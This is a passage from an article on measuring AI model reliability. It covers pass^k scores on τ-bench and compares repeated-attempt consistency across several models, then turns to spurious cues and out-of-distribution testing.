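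Neither agent is better for every purpose. If a program can check the result, as with some coding tasks, the 43% agent can try again until it succeeds. If nobody checks, the other agent is easier to manage, because a company can find the tasks it fails and give them to people.

Since pₜ is unknown, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for the task as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. The method is correct on average, although this result is well below 0.9⁸ = 43%. If the true success rate is 90%, the estimate averages 43% over many repetitions of the test, whereas (c/n)⁸ averages 55%.

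In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o's score on retail tasks fell from about 61% when it had to succeed once to about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would have fallen to 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time.

The 20 attempts per task by Li and colleagues show the same contrast in newer models.

| Model | Average success | Solved in all 20 attempts | Never solved |
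|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks (47.5%) | 106 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 tasks (25.2%) | 45 tasks |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 tasks (16.2%) | 67 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks (45.6%) | 147 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks (13.4%) | 31 tasks |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by one point. Kimi-K3 solved 408 of the 507 tasks on some attempts but not others, compared with 129 for GPT-6 Astra.

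Scores that require 20 successes in a row are very sensitive to faults in the test itself. If something other than the agent spoils 2% of attempts, even a perfect agent has only a 67% chance of 20 straight successes. Here a language model plays the customer, and it sometimes makes things up. In an audit of a sample of conversations, two other language models judged that the simulated customer's instructions did not support 10.4% of its follow-up messages to GPT-5.4, compared with 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers often disagreed with such verdicts, but part of the gap between these two models' scores could come from the simulated customers.

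A wrong answer key makes the agent fail the task every time, which lowers the average but looks like perfect consistency. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, citing an earlier finding of errors in the other 24.

They measure consistency separately from success, as the average of (2pₜ − 1)². The two invented agents would score 64% and 100%, but an agent that always fails would also score 100%. With five runs per task, as in their study, the measure also overstates consistency. A task that the agent solves half the time should score zero but averages 20%. Even so, consistency was low for all 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools on each.

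Success over repeated attempts can also be reported by category. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports pass^3, the share of tasks an agent gets right in all three attempts, separately for three types of analytical task. On one type, 11 of 13 agents scored zero and the best agent scored 11%. An overall score can also hide changes between versions of an agent, because a new version may become reliable on some tasks and unreliable on as many others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task with paired statistical tests.

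### Spurious cues in language and vision-language models

Multiple-choice tests give a model cues unrelated to the subject. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* tests SlideChat, a model that answers questions about pathology slides. Removing the slide or substituting the wrong one did not detectably change its accuracy. The score is therefore not evidence that SlideChat uses the slide, much as a model can score well on Waterbirds without relying on the bird.

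*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied misleading cues within the image. The researchers identified misleading attributes in an initial set of difficult images and generated new images with and without them. Accuracy was 31 to 50 points lower when the attribute was present, depending on the model, and prompts that told the models how to avoid the error did not solve the problem. Training on a varied set of such images improved accuracy on attributes outside that set but lowered it somewhat on ordinary images. The researchers chose the attributes because they caused errors, so the gaps don't show how often such failures occur in use. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studied a similar problem in text, spurious correlations between sentence structure and subject area.

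### What counts as out of distribution

Measuring out-of-distribution accuracy requires comparing the test data with the training data, which outsiders can't inspect for most leading models. The same uncertainty affected the tests of vision-language models on OODSelect's images. Testers can only choose questions that are unlikely to have been in the training data, and they commonly do so in three ways.

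One way to test a language model on unseen text is to use material written after its training ended. This rules out exact copies in the training data, provided the developer's stated cutoff date is correct and the model can't search the web. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tests models on the limits of their own knowledge, includes small models trained only on text from before fixed dates between 2014 and 2022. Their cutoffs are known, but they often can't follow the format of a multiple-choice question, so they represent leading models poorly.

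New material may still be of a familiar kind, since a new exam can reuse an old problem. It may also be harder than the older material, and, as with the wheat detectors, measuring how much harder requires a second model trained on data from both periods. The material also stops being new when developers train their next model on more recent text.

Private test sets can last longer. *τ-bench* now has a banking section that imitates a company's internal knowledge by leaving the bank's policy out of the agent's instructions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that leading models' published results are around 25% for a single attempt, and about 40% when the instructions include the key documents. Missing knowledge therefore explains about 15 points, and most attempts fail even with the documents supplied, so a low score on private material reflects more than unfamiliarity. Secrecy also makes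 errors harder to find. Outside researchers could discover the 24 faulty airline tasks because those tasks were public. A tester who runs a private set on a commercial model also usually has to send the questions to the model's developer.

The remaining option is to alter known problems, as *The Wording Effect* does. A large drop in accuracy could mean that the model had memorised the original wording or that the new wording is confusing. Rewording newly written problems in the same ways would help separate the two explanations, because the model can't have memorised those problems. A small drop doesn't rule out memorisation, because rewording leaves the answer unchanged, and a model that has memorised the answer may still recognise the problem and repeat it. Changing the numbers in a problem prevents this, but the tester then has to work out a new answer and check that the problem has not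 become harder.
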